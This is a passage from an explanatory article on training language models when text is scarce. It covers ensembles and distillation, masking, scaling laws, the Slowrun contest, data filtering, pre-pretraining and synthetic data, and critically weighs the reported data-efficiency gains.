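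The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The team fitted a curve to ensembles of each model size, then fitted another curve to the asymptotes of those curves. Repeating the runs for the single-model recipe with three random seeds moved its asymptote by no more than 0.02, but the other estimates involve more steps. The best ensemble the team trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each and a data efficiency of 3.75. (The standard recipe's loss has the same digits by coincidence.) Most of the gain is therefore real at this scale, but these results don't show whether it would hold in training runs thousands of times larger.

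### Turning an ensemble back into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distilling the ensemble into a single model avoids most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an eight-model ensemble generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, and the student's was 3.36. The best model of the student's size trained without a teacher reached 3.57. By the team's calculation, the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model.

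Distillation also worked with a single teacher no larger than the student. A student with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text plus text from such a teacher, reached a loss of about 3.43, which equals the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the original text alone.

This is surprising because the teacher was trained only on the original 200 million tokens. The team's explanation, again from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that the student starts from different random parameters, so it would learn somewhat different things from the text by itself. Training it on the teacher's output as well combines what the two models learn, much as an ensemble would. Keeping the real text in the mixture was essential. Kim and colleagues regard the generated text as a form of synthetic data, related to paraphrases of web pages.

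### Seventeen times less mathematical text

The largest figure in the paper comes from a different setting. Kim and colleagues took an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematical web text. The full dataset has 73 billion tokens, but they allowed themselves only 4 billion. The score is an average over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average score |
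|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble beat the model trained on the full dataset, which the team reports as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The team did not use strong weight decay because it didn't help here.

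The comparison favors the ensemble. A batch is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Using smaller batches raised the score on 4 billion tokens by 3.9 points, but the run on 73 billion tokens didn't get this improvement. If smaller batches had added 1.4 points to that run's score, it would have beaten the ensemble. The figure of 17.5 is therefore the gain over the settings people had been using, and the gain over well-chosen settings is probably a good deal smaller.

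Still, this may be the most practical of the results, since specialised text is already scarce and eight copies of a small model are affordable. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, similarly argued that it makes sense to use every trick available when the data is solutions written by experts at $100 an hour.

### Hiding part of the text

Changing the text a little on each pass also makes it harder to memorise. In the masked-input regularisation of Xu and colleagues, the training program makes a copy of each passage and replaces a random selection of its tokens with blanks. The model then learns to predict the next token in both versions:

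$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the damaged copy counts. A model that has memorised a sentence by its exact opening words can't rely on them when some are missing, so it has to learn patterns that hold more widely. Training takes more computation because the model processes two versions of everything, but running the finished model takes no extra computation.

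On 100 million tokens, adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the loss at every model size and with every random seed the team tried. It lowered the loss by an average of 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and about 0.03, from 3.347 to 3.317, for one with 1.4 billion. Masking also helped on a dataset of mostly computer code, using settings chosen on ordinary text.

The effect on benchmarks was harder to interpret. The most striking result was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where masking raised the score from 45% to 55%. But 45% is worse than guessing. Most of the other changes were small.

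### A scaling law for scarce text

To convert these gains into an amount of text, Xu and colleagues needed a scaling law that works when text is scarce. The Chinchilla law treats the effects of model size and data as independent, so it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In their experiments, the extra text helped large models more. A small model can't absorb everything in 100 million tokens, so it gains less from another 300 million.

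Their alternative, SoftQ, puts the two terms inside one bracket:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters and $U$ the number of unique tokens. The first term in the bracket dominates when the model is small, so adding text has little effect. A larger model likewise makes little difference when text is scarce, because the second term dominates. The constant $\rho$ determines how sharp the transition between the two cases is.

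The team fitted several laws to runs on up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the losses of runs on 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for Muennighoff's repeated-data formula. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' runs best.

For infinitely large models without masking, the fitted law becomes

$$L = 0.306 + 2.249\,U^{-0.125},$$

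with $U$ in billions. Xu and colleagues estimated the loss of infinitely large models *with* masking, and found that models without it would need 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text to match them.

Much of that 1.3 seems to come from the extrapolation to infinite size. On the same curve, the gain of 0.03 measured on 100 million tokens equals the gain from only about a tenth more text. The curve is also unreliable for large datasets. For the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on, it gives a loss of about 0.98, far below 1.82, the minimum for any amount of text under the corrected Chinchilla law. The curve and the Chinchilla law are based on different text and tokenizers, which may explain part of the gap, but a curve fitted to at most 400 million tokens isn't enough to determine the loss at 15 trillion.

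### Do diffusion models learn more from the same text?

Masking is also the basis of *diffusion* language models. Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict text from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage, using the words on both sides. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task each time.

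In 2025 two research teams, led by Mihir Prabhudesai and Jinjie Ni, reported that diffusion models beat autoregressive ones when both train repeatedly on limited text. If that were true in general, developers short of text would have a reason to switch to diffusion models.

Xu and colleagues noticed that these comparisons had used the customary weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. They repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters, and then tried much stronger weight decay:

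| Loss | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model was ahead by 0.28 with the usual setting, but its advantage disappeared with strong weight decay. Results at two other model sizes were similarly close.

This doesn't show that autoregressive models are better. The figure for the diffusion model is an upper bound, so its true loss may be lower than 3.48. The team also tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive model and used the same value for the diffusion model. But most of diffusion's reported advantage came from comparing it with a poorly regularised autoregressive model. Random masking does seem to reduce memorisation, and developers can get some of that benefit by adding it to an ordinary autoregressive model.

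### The tenfold claim

In Slowrun, an open contest run by the AI research company Q Labs, entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on time or computation, and the lowest validation loss wins. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, had matched what a standard recipe achieves with a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

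The method combined ensembling and strong regularisation with a trick called *looping*. Each model has 30 layers, which normally process a token in order. Halfway through training, Q Labs began sending every token through layers 15 to 24 four extra times before it reached the last five layers. The model does more computation for each token without gaining any parameters.

A critic on Hacker News objected that Slowrun's announcement used compute-optimal training as its baseline, although developers routinely train small models on 10 to 400 times more text than is compute-optimal. A member of the project agreed about current practice but said Slowrun's models are enormous for their data by any standard. The critic also argued that anyone with spare computation can generate more data. The reply was that researchers in robotics and biology have every incentive to do this and still lack data.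 The critic answered that the claim was only about language models.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) explain in *q0*, a later Q Labs paper, how the contest calculates data efficiency. The reference curve comes from nanochat, a simple public training recipe, which reaches a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens, 3.37 on 400 million and 3.05 on a billion. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 epochs, reached 3.0476 on 100 million tokens. According to the curve, nanochat would need 996 million tokens to reach that loss, so the ensemble is about ten times as data-efficient.

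The same paper reports that one Q Labs model with ordinary training reached a loss of 3.80 after one epoch and 3.365 after four, equivalent to about 230 million and 400 million tokens on the reference curve. A better model and four ordinary epochs therefore give a fourfold gain, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for the ensemble and everything else. The tenfold figure is correct as the contest defines it, but anyone with a good recipe could get the larger of these two factors without an ensemble.

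Another reader asked how much computation the method needs when both training and use are counted. The eight models together processed 25.6 billion tokens in training to match a recipe given one billion, and using the ensemble requires running every model for every token. Someone replied that an ensemble can easily be distilled into one model. Kim and colleagues' 83% makes that plausible, but Mandal and colleagues say they didn't try it, so nobody has shown a single model with tenfold efficiency on this test.

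In *NanoGPT Slowrun*, the Hacker News discussion of the contest's launch, a reader warned that entrants might overfit to the validation text. Entrants choose their methods by the loss on that text, so over time they may select methods that suit it in particular. Samip Dahal of Q Labs agreed, but thought each choice revealed too little about the validation text for this to be a problem yet. He said the contest would later switch to different text.

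### From ten to thirteen

Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful. Mandal and colleagues' q0 method produces many members from one training run, which consists of two-epoch cycles. At the start of each cycle, the program raises the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, so that the model leaves its current solution and explores others. It then lowers the rate until the model settles, and saves a copy. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learns to imitate the previous one, which the team calls *chain distillation*. Finally, the program uses a small amount of held-out text to set the weight of each copy's predictions.

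q0 raised data efficiency from 10 to 12 with 256 epochs in total, the same number as the older ensemble of eight. It needed only about 56 epochs to match that ensemble. Chain distillation contributed part of the gain. Without it, the loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028, equivalent to an efficiency of about 10.8.

Increasing training from 256 to 960 epochs raised the figure only from 12 to 12.9. The 12-fold result also involved running all 128 saved copies for every token, although ensembles of 16 were only slightly worse.

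The improvement appears in test scores as well as in the loss. The 960-epoch ensemble averaged 66% on three sets of simple questions, which corresponds to 16 times as much text on nanochat's curve. That curve is nearly flat in this range, so a score one percentage point lower would have corresponded to 13 times as much text.

### The comparison with human learners

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. BabyLM, an academic contest that readers compared with Slowrun, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. That is about 125 million tokens, close to the size of Slowrun's dataset. Llama 3 trained on 120,000 times as many tokens as BabyLM allows.

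After 960 epochs, Q Labs' best ensemble answered only 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy correctly. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions on which guessing scores 25%, and a thirteen-year-old would presumably do much better than the ensemble. If a brain can learn so much more from a similar number of words, a tenfold gain over nanochat is far from the limit. Tom Davidson makes the same argument using teenagers who learn to drive in 20 hours.

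The usual objection is that a child doesn't start from nothing. A commenter on Hacker News wrote that their brain had been "learning" for half a billion years before they were born. Another answered that the human genome holds about 1.5 gigabytes, while the parameters of DeepSeek's V3 model take up around 800 gigabytes. A genome that small can't contain much detailed knowledge, and writing is too recent an invention for evolution to have prepared people for it. On this view, people mainly inherit a very good way of learning. Others in the thread thought counting bytes was too crude, because living cells pass on more than a DNA sequence.

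The objection is strongest as a point about how hard it could be to find a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution may have needed an immense search to find one, and researchers have no guarantee of doing so soon. But the objection doesn't show that such a method is impossible, since every child's brain already uses one.

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words describe, so counting only words understates how much information they receive. Epoch AI uses a rough conversion of 30 tokens per second of video. At that rate, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day takes in some 6 billion tokens of sight over about 200 million seconds by the age of 13. This is about 50 times as much as the words, but Llama 3's training text is still 2,400 times larger. Even if the conversion is ten times too low, the training text is more than 200 times larger. People who are blind from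 birth learn to speak fluently without any visual input.

Other differences are harder to quantify. Children choose what to look at, ask questions and find out what happens when they act, while a model training on web pages can do none of this. Some of the human advantage may come from this experience, and a better way of learning from a fixed body of text wouldn't reproduce that part of the advantage.

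The human example is also better evidence that undiscovered methods exist than that extra computation can replace new text. A child hears most sentences only once, whereas each model in Q Labs' original ensemble trained on its text 32 times.

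## The view that better-chosen text can replace more text

The Chinchilla law treats every token as equal, but a model presumably learns less from a page of spam than from a page of a textbook. Supporters of data selection conclude that a developer can make up for a shortage of text by choosing better text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion selected tokens, and it scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66% after training on 15 trillion tokens.

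It's less clear that choosing better text postpones a data wall. Li and colleagues discarded more than 98% of a 240-trillion-token crawl to build the web part of their dataset. Selection reduces the amount of text a model trains on, but it requires far more raw text for each training token.

### From web pages to a training set

*DataComp-LM* makes its pipeline public and tests the stages separately. Each comparison changes only the data and keeps the model size, training recipe and number of tokens fixed.

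A web page arrives as code, with menus and adverts around the main text, so the first step is to extract that text. Common Crawl supplies text it has already extracted, but models trained on text extracted by stricter software performed better.

*Heuristic filters* then apply simple rules. One checks the language, another drops pages full of repeated lines, and a third requires at least two common English words such as "the" or "of". *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that on a sample of the same crawl, the language rule alone leaves 28% of the tokens and the full set of rules leaves 13%.

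*Deduplication* removes copies, which waste computation and encourage memorisation. One method, MinHash, gives each document a short fingerprint and looks for similar fingerprints. Another, the Bloom filter, keeps a compact record of the text it has already processed. The two methods produced equally good models.

A *quality classifier* ranks what remains. Li and colleagues used fastText, a small program that scores a page by its words and word pairs. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages, then kept the top 10% of the pages it ranked. The examples of good text that worked best were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

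The last step is *source weighting*, which sets how much of the training text comes from each source. A common recipe takes two-thirds from the web and the rest from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites.

The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. Model sizes differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

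| Choice | Alternative | Chosen or tested option |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Common Crawl's own text: 20.7 | Stricter extractor: 24.1 |
| Quality filter | Heuristic rules only: 27.5 | Rules and fastText: 30.2 |
| Examples of good text | Wikipedia: 35.7 | Instructions and Reddit explanations: 41.0 |
| Share kept | Top 20%: 38.7 | Top 10%: 41.0 |
| Source weighting | Filtered web only: 31.1 | One-third from other sources: 29.9 |

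Adding the other sources helped weaker web datasets but hurt this one. The team still added code and mathematics for their largest run, because they wanted the model to be useful for both.

Deduplication can also make training data worse, because people tend to copy good pages. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) sampled text from the finished dataset, which still contained many copies. A model trained on a random sample scored 44.4. When they removed all the duplicates before sampling, the score fell to 41.7, since widely copied pages were no longer more likely to be selected. Keeping one copy of each page that had at least seven duplicates gave 45.8, even though this discarded over 96% of the documents.

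### Filtering for the test

Researchers choose filters by benchmark scores, so critics worry that the filters select text that resembles benchmarks and throw away variety. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested selecting such text deliberately. The team ranked web pages by similarity to benchmark questions, avoiding the questions used for scoring, and kept the top 10%. A model trained on this text needed 2.1 times less computation than one using the *DataComp-LM* filter to reach the same average score on ten standard benchmarks.

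They then tested the models on 39 other benchmarks, and also built a filter aimed at those 39:

| Filter | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The critics are right about narrow targets, since the filter aimed at the ten benchmarks gained 1.7 points on them but lost 2.1 on the others. But the filter aimed at 39 varied benchmarks matched *DataComp-LM*'s filter on ten benchmarks it had not targeted, so a filter with a broad enough target can select data that trains a generally capable model.

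That filter and *DataComp-LM*'s agreed on only 32% of the documents they kept, yet the resulting models were almost equally good. One filter rejected most of what the other selected, so it is hard to believe that the rejected text was worthless. A 2025 result by Thiziri Nait Saada and co-authors, which Mohri and colleagues cite, adds to the doubt by showing that a quality classifier may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

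Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and retrained, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. But the benchmarks are overwhelmingly in English, and so is the text that the language rule keeps. For a model meant to know Chinese or Swahili, that rule does more harm than any quality classifier.

### Strict filters and repeated text

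A strict filter leaves fewer unique tokens, so a developer with a large training budget has to repeat them more often. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of lightly cleaned text. A filter that keeps the best 10% leaves 1 trillion, and one that keeps the best 30% leaves 3 trillion. The repeated-data formula of Muennighoff and his co-authors gives the number of fresh tokens that each choice is worth:

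| Tokens processed in training | 10% filter | 30% filter | Extra value per token the strict filter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 3 epochs, worth 2.9 trillion | 1 epoch, worth 3.0 trillion | 4% |
| 12 trillion | 12 epochs, worth 8.9 trillion | 4 epochs, worth 11.2 trillion | 26% |
| 30 trillion | 30 epochs, worth 14.1 trillion | 10 epochs, worth 23.4 trillion | 67% |

For the smallest budget, the strict filter wins if its tokens are on average just over 4% more valuable than those of the looser filter. For the largest, they have to be 67% more valuable. The quality of the text doesn't change with the budget, so as the budget grows the looser filter eventually wins. (The example treats quality as if it multiplied the number of tokens, which is a simplification, and the formula becomes unreliable at somewhat more than 30 epochs.)

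Strictly filtered text can remain useful when repeated many times. Fang and colleagues trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters for ten epochs on the *DataComp-LM* dataset. It beat a model trained for one epoch on the ten-times-larger collection from which the dataset had been selected. By the formula, ten epochs on the same text are worth 7.8 epochs of new text, so the selected tokens must have been at least 28% more valuable than the larger collection's average token. The result depended on stronger weight decay, and doubling it raised the score from 48.9 to 52.3. Fang and colleagues expect the larger collection to do better once text is much scarcer than computation, because a developer could then repeat that collection a few times too.

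They also repeated individual documents, using up to four copies of the best and fewer of the rest. This worked best when the dataset was only about twice the size of the training budget. With plenty of text to choose from, one copy of each of the best documents worked just as well.

Repetition is only one of the reasons for loosening a filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same trend in models that never repeated any text: the best share to keep rose from 3% for a run of $10^{20}$ operations to 30% for one of $10^{23}$. Larger models seem to learn more from messy, varied text. The team fitted the percentage to keep as

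$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25},$$

where $C$ is the computation used for training. This reaches 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, less than a tenth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The team warned that another curve might fit better near 100%, and their starting text had already passed some cleaning. The best filter also loosened much more slowly when they trained a model of fixed size on more and more tokens, so developers of small, heavily overtrained models have reason to stay strict for longer.

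### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough computation should filter training data at all. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of the sample, and trained models of many sizes for many epochs on each.

A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss. It beat even the English-only version, even though it included text in other languages and the team measured loss mainly on English. The team explains that a large model has enough room to learn the junk separately, without disturbing what it learns from good text.

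They then made the sample worse by adding documents with the words in random order. In the 330-million-parameter model, this lowered the loss after enough training, except with the largest amount of shuffled text, where training ended before the loss levelled off. A model can still learn from shuffled text because related words appear together. For example, a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris".

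False statements in otherwise normal prose should do more harm, since a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge them. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. The check was brief and covered a few subjects, and the crawl ended before 2023, at a time when the web held much less machine-written text than it does now.

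The team predicts from its scaling laws that, for the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text cleaned with heuristic rules at around $10^{30}$ operations, 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. It cites a forecast that the largest training runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030. The team's own prediction is a long extrapolation, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a crawl 24,000 times larger.

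Filtering will therefore remain worthwhile for years, mainly because it saves computation. But developers can use the discarded text later, and Epoch AI's estimate of how much of the web is usable may be too low for a developer with vast computation. Even so, using all the discarded text would postpone a data wall by less than two years. Developers may also find it cheaper to have a model rewrite poor pages than to train on them as they are.

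### Choosing text during training

A developer can select text while the model trains instead of fixing the dataset in advance. *Example-level* selection scores whole passages, often using the model's current predictions, and trains the model on the most useful ones. *Token-level* selection gives the model the whole passage but counts its prediction errors on only some of the tokens.

Rho-1, a token-level method that Zhenghao Lin and co-authors published in 2024, uses a second model trained on high-quality text as a reference. For each token it calculates

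$$\text{excess loss} = L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{reference}}.$$

The excess is large when the reference model can predict a token and the model in training can't yet. It is small for words that both models predict easily and for strings, such as serial numbers, that neither can predict. Training on the tokens with the largest excess therefore concentrates on what the model can still learn. It also lets a developer use the useful sentences on a mediocre page without having to keep or discard the whole page.

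Selecting tokens can be more precise than selecting documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an attempt to keep medical knowledge out of models. For the largest models, removing individual medical tokens hurt performance on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation. Removing whole documents had the effect of only about a 30-fold cut, presumably because much medical text appears in documents about other things.

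That experiment was about removing a capability, though, so it doesn't establish that well-chosen tokens can replace additional ones. If Mohri and colleagues are right that large models eventually learn even from junk, the benefit of ignoring poor tokens may also shrink as computation grows.

### Artificial sequences before text

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of text a model needs to learn a language by first training it briefly on artificial sequences that aren't language. This stage is called *pre-pretraining*, and a program can generate unlimited quantities of the sequences. One kind consists of nested brackets, such as ([()][]), in which every bracket eventually closes. Another records a grid of coloured cells that changes step by step under a fixed, randomly chosen rule. The sequences contain no facts, but to predict them a model must keep track of things that appeared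 much earlier, as it must with prose.

Dan Lee and co-authors found in 2026 that a training stage of 164 million grid tokens lowered a 1.6-billion-parameter model's *perplexity* (the exponential of the loss) by 5.7%.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, published in October, tested whether the stage is worth its computation. They gave every method the same total budget and spent between 1% and 10% of it on artificial sequences or computer code, in three settings:

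- Text was scarce, with 100 million unique tokens and a budget of $10^{18}$ operations.
- Text was plentiful, with budgets from $10^{18}$ to $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations.
- A model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal.

Pre-pretraining did not significantly lower the loss on ordinary text in any of them. When text was scarce, repeating it was a better use of the computation.

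The test with scarce text was fairly mild. A budget of $10^{18}$ operations lets a model of the size tested process about 300 million tokens, or three epochs, and text loses little value in three epochs. Artificial sequences might compare better with text repeated for 30 epochs. On the other hand, the models were trained without weight decay, and using it could have made the repeated text more useful.

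Pre-pretraining did help when it didn't use up any of the budget for text. Models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text reached a lower loss with the extra stage, but by a billion tokens the advantage had disappeared in models with well-chosen starting parameters. A developer with trillions of tokens therefore has little reason to expect a benefit.

Those starting parameters also explain much of the earlier enthusiasm for pre-pretraining. When Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee's experiments, pre-pretraining improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed the scale of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0% and eliminated the difference between the two methods. As with diffusion models, the new method had been compared with a poorly tuned baseline.

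The model's ability to predict the artificial sequences also began to decline as soon as training on text started. Mixing the sequences into every batch prevented this, but brought no clear improvement on ordinary text. In 2026, Atsuki Yamaguchi and co-authors did report better benchmark scores from pre-pretraining at a larger scale, but they didn't claim a lower loss or vary the starting parameters.

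## The view that models can write their own training text

A developer who has run out of good training text can ask a language model to write more. At first glance this shouldn't help, because anything the model writes should already be contained in the text it learned from.

Supporters of synthetic data have two answers. The first is that the teacher may have trained on text that the student hasn't, and so can pass on knowledge that is new to the student. The second is that the information was already in the student's own text, and the new version makes it easier to learn. The first answer is useful to anyone with access to a better model, but it doesn't help the developer a data wall would stop, who has already trained on all the text there is.

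### Four ways to generate text

*Rephrasing* rewrites an existing page, which supplies the facts. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) asked a teacher model to rewrite each web page as a Wikipedia-style article with the same content. The articles average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original pages, so a rewrite usually loses detail, but it provides a second wording. A student that reads the same fact in several wordings gains less from memorising any one of them. Xu and colleagues' masked tokens have a similar effect. The teacher may also fill a gap from its own knowledge or introduce a mistake.

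A teacher can also turn a page into *questions and answers*. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a study from the AI company Hugging Face, tested prompts that ask for a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. The page still supplies most of the facts, but the teacher decides what is worth asking. A worked solution can state conclusions that nobody had written down, because working out 17% of 4,300 takes computation and no further knowledge of the world. (It can also be wrong, which is why some developers add a verifier.)

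In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) generated *textbooks* by picking keywords at random from web pages and asking a teacher model for chapters with explanations, examples and exercises. A few keywords carry almost no information, so nearly all of a chapter's content comes from what the teacher model learned in training, and this method depends on that knowledge more than the other three do.

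*Inserted reasoning* keeps the original page and adds passages to it. Kim and colleagues cut each page at several points and had the teacher write a passage at each cut explaining how the text before the cut leads to the text after it. The logical steps can come from computation, as in a worked solution. But they also prompted the teacher to supply missing background knowledge, which has to come from its own training.

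### What computation can supply without any text

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested an extreme case by training two small models from random parameters without any data from the natural world. One model writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the other model learns to predict the bytes they output. The first model earns a reward when its programs move the second model's parameters in the direction those parameters have recently been moving. Random noise earns little because it gives no consistent direction. The second model's loss on web text, images, music and speech fell along a smooth curve as computation grew. Programs drawn at random from the same programming language led to much slower progress.

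The team explains this by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla law, $B/D^{\beta}$, into two terms that add up: $B/D_c^{\beta}$ and $C/D_u^{\gamma}$.

$D_c$ is contingent information, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. $D_u$ is structure that appears in many kinds of data, such as copying, nesting and counting. Computation can generate more $D_u$, but $D_c$ has to come from the world. Real text contains both, so an ordinary scaling law can't show which of them is scarce.

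All of these models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team chose its training settings partly by the loss on web text, so a little information from that text influenced the training. Training on text generated from simple artificial grammars also gave better results on prose and code than self-play did. Stern and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because artificial sequences weren't worth training on once a student model had real text. A developer with trillions of tokens may already have all the $D_u$ it can use.

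The distinction still helps compare methods. Rephrasing mostly makes a page's contingent facts easier to learn, while worked solutions and inserted reasoning may add structure too. Textbooks add contingent facts from the teacher.

### Rephrased pages against textbooks

Kang and colleagues compared three kinds of synthetic text: pages rephrased in clear prose, pages rephrased as questions and answers, and textbooks. Their main study covers about 600 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A single model with 7 billion parameters generated all the synthetic text. For each kind, they trained models on synthetic text alone and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic, then measured the loss on a broad range of human-written English.

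| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No better |
| One-third rephrased pages | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |

Training about 400 further models, with up to 1 billion parameters, narrowed down the best share of synthetic text. For clear prose it was about 30% at every size. For questions and answers it fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

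The speed-up of 5 to 10 times is probably an overestimate. The web text was an unfiltered crawl, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning the text, which a filter would do with less computation. The figure also leaves out the computation the teacher used.

Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the filtered *DataComp-LM* dataset. They trained students with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half from web pages with high ratings for educational quality. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks:

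| Synthetic format | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 | 15.20 |
| Tables | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 | 12.32 |
| Wikipedia-style prose | 13.14 | not given |

The good web text in *DataComp-LM* scored 13.77 on its own, above plain rephrasing and below the structured formats. Part of the structured formats' advantage may come from resembling the tests. With the best teacher, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

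The same study tested whether rewriting poor pages could enlarge the stock of usable text. A student trained only on the highly rated pages scored 11.82. Replacing half of them with rewritten poor pages raised the score to 12.99, and the team concludes that rewriting turns noise into useful text. But an equal mixture of rewritten poor pages and *DataComp-LM* scored 12.62, below the 13.77 of *DataComp-LM* alone. So rewritten poor pages were better than more of a mediocre dataset but worse than more of a good one. However, the students didn't have to repeat any of the good text, and rewritten pages might compare better with its tenth repetition.

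### Small teachers are usually enough

In two studies, bigger teachers wrote better training text only up to a point. Kang and colleagues found that a teacher with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and was consistently worse for clear prose. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, the improvement stopped at a smaller size. Students with 6.2 billion parameters scored 14.39 with a teacher of 270 million parameters, 16.85 with one of 1 billion and 16.69 with one of 27 billion.

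Variety in a teacher model's output seems to matter more than the model's size. Niklaus and colleagues compared 10,000 maths problems from each of several teachers. Qwen 3 followed the instructions closely, but 7,619 of its outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2's output was sloppier, and in a smaller sample only 68% of its problems had complete solutions. Student models nevertheless learned more from SmolLM2's text. Generating text with SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, also took little compute. The team used it to produce a public dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, while an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, from a teacher with 70 billion parameters, took about 352,000.

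### How much of the training text to rewrite

Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text, twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, offer a likely explanation. They include the cost of rewriting in the budget:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

Here $R$ is the share of training tokens that are rewritten, and $N_r$ is the number of parameters in the teacher. The teacher needs two operations per parameter to read each source token and two to write each new token.

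The best share rose with the compute budget and depended on the test. For loss on general web text, it was under 10% at $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations and 32% at $10^{22}$. For question-answering, it approaches 77% as the budget grows, and for maths and code it reached 100%. Kang and colleagues measured loss on general text, while Niklaus and colleagues mostly measured question-answering, so both recommendations may be right for what they measured.

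Kang and colleagues also projected that larger models would tolerate less synthetic text. To test their own law, Roberts and colleagues trained models with 22 billion parameters on the $10^{22}$ budget. With 32% rewritten text, the loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for web text alone. The rewriting used less than 2% of the computation because the teacher was much smaller than the student.

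### Megadocs

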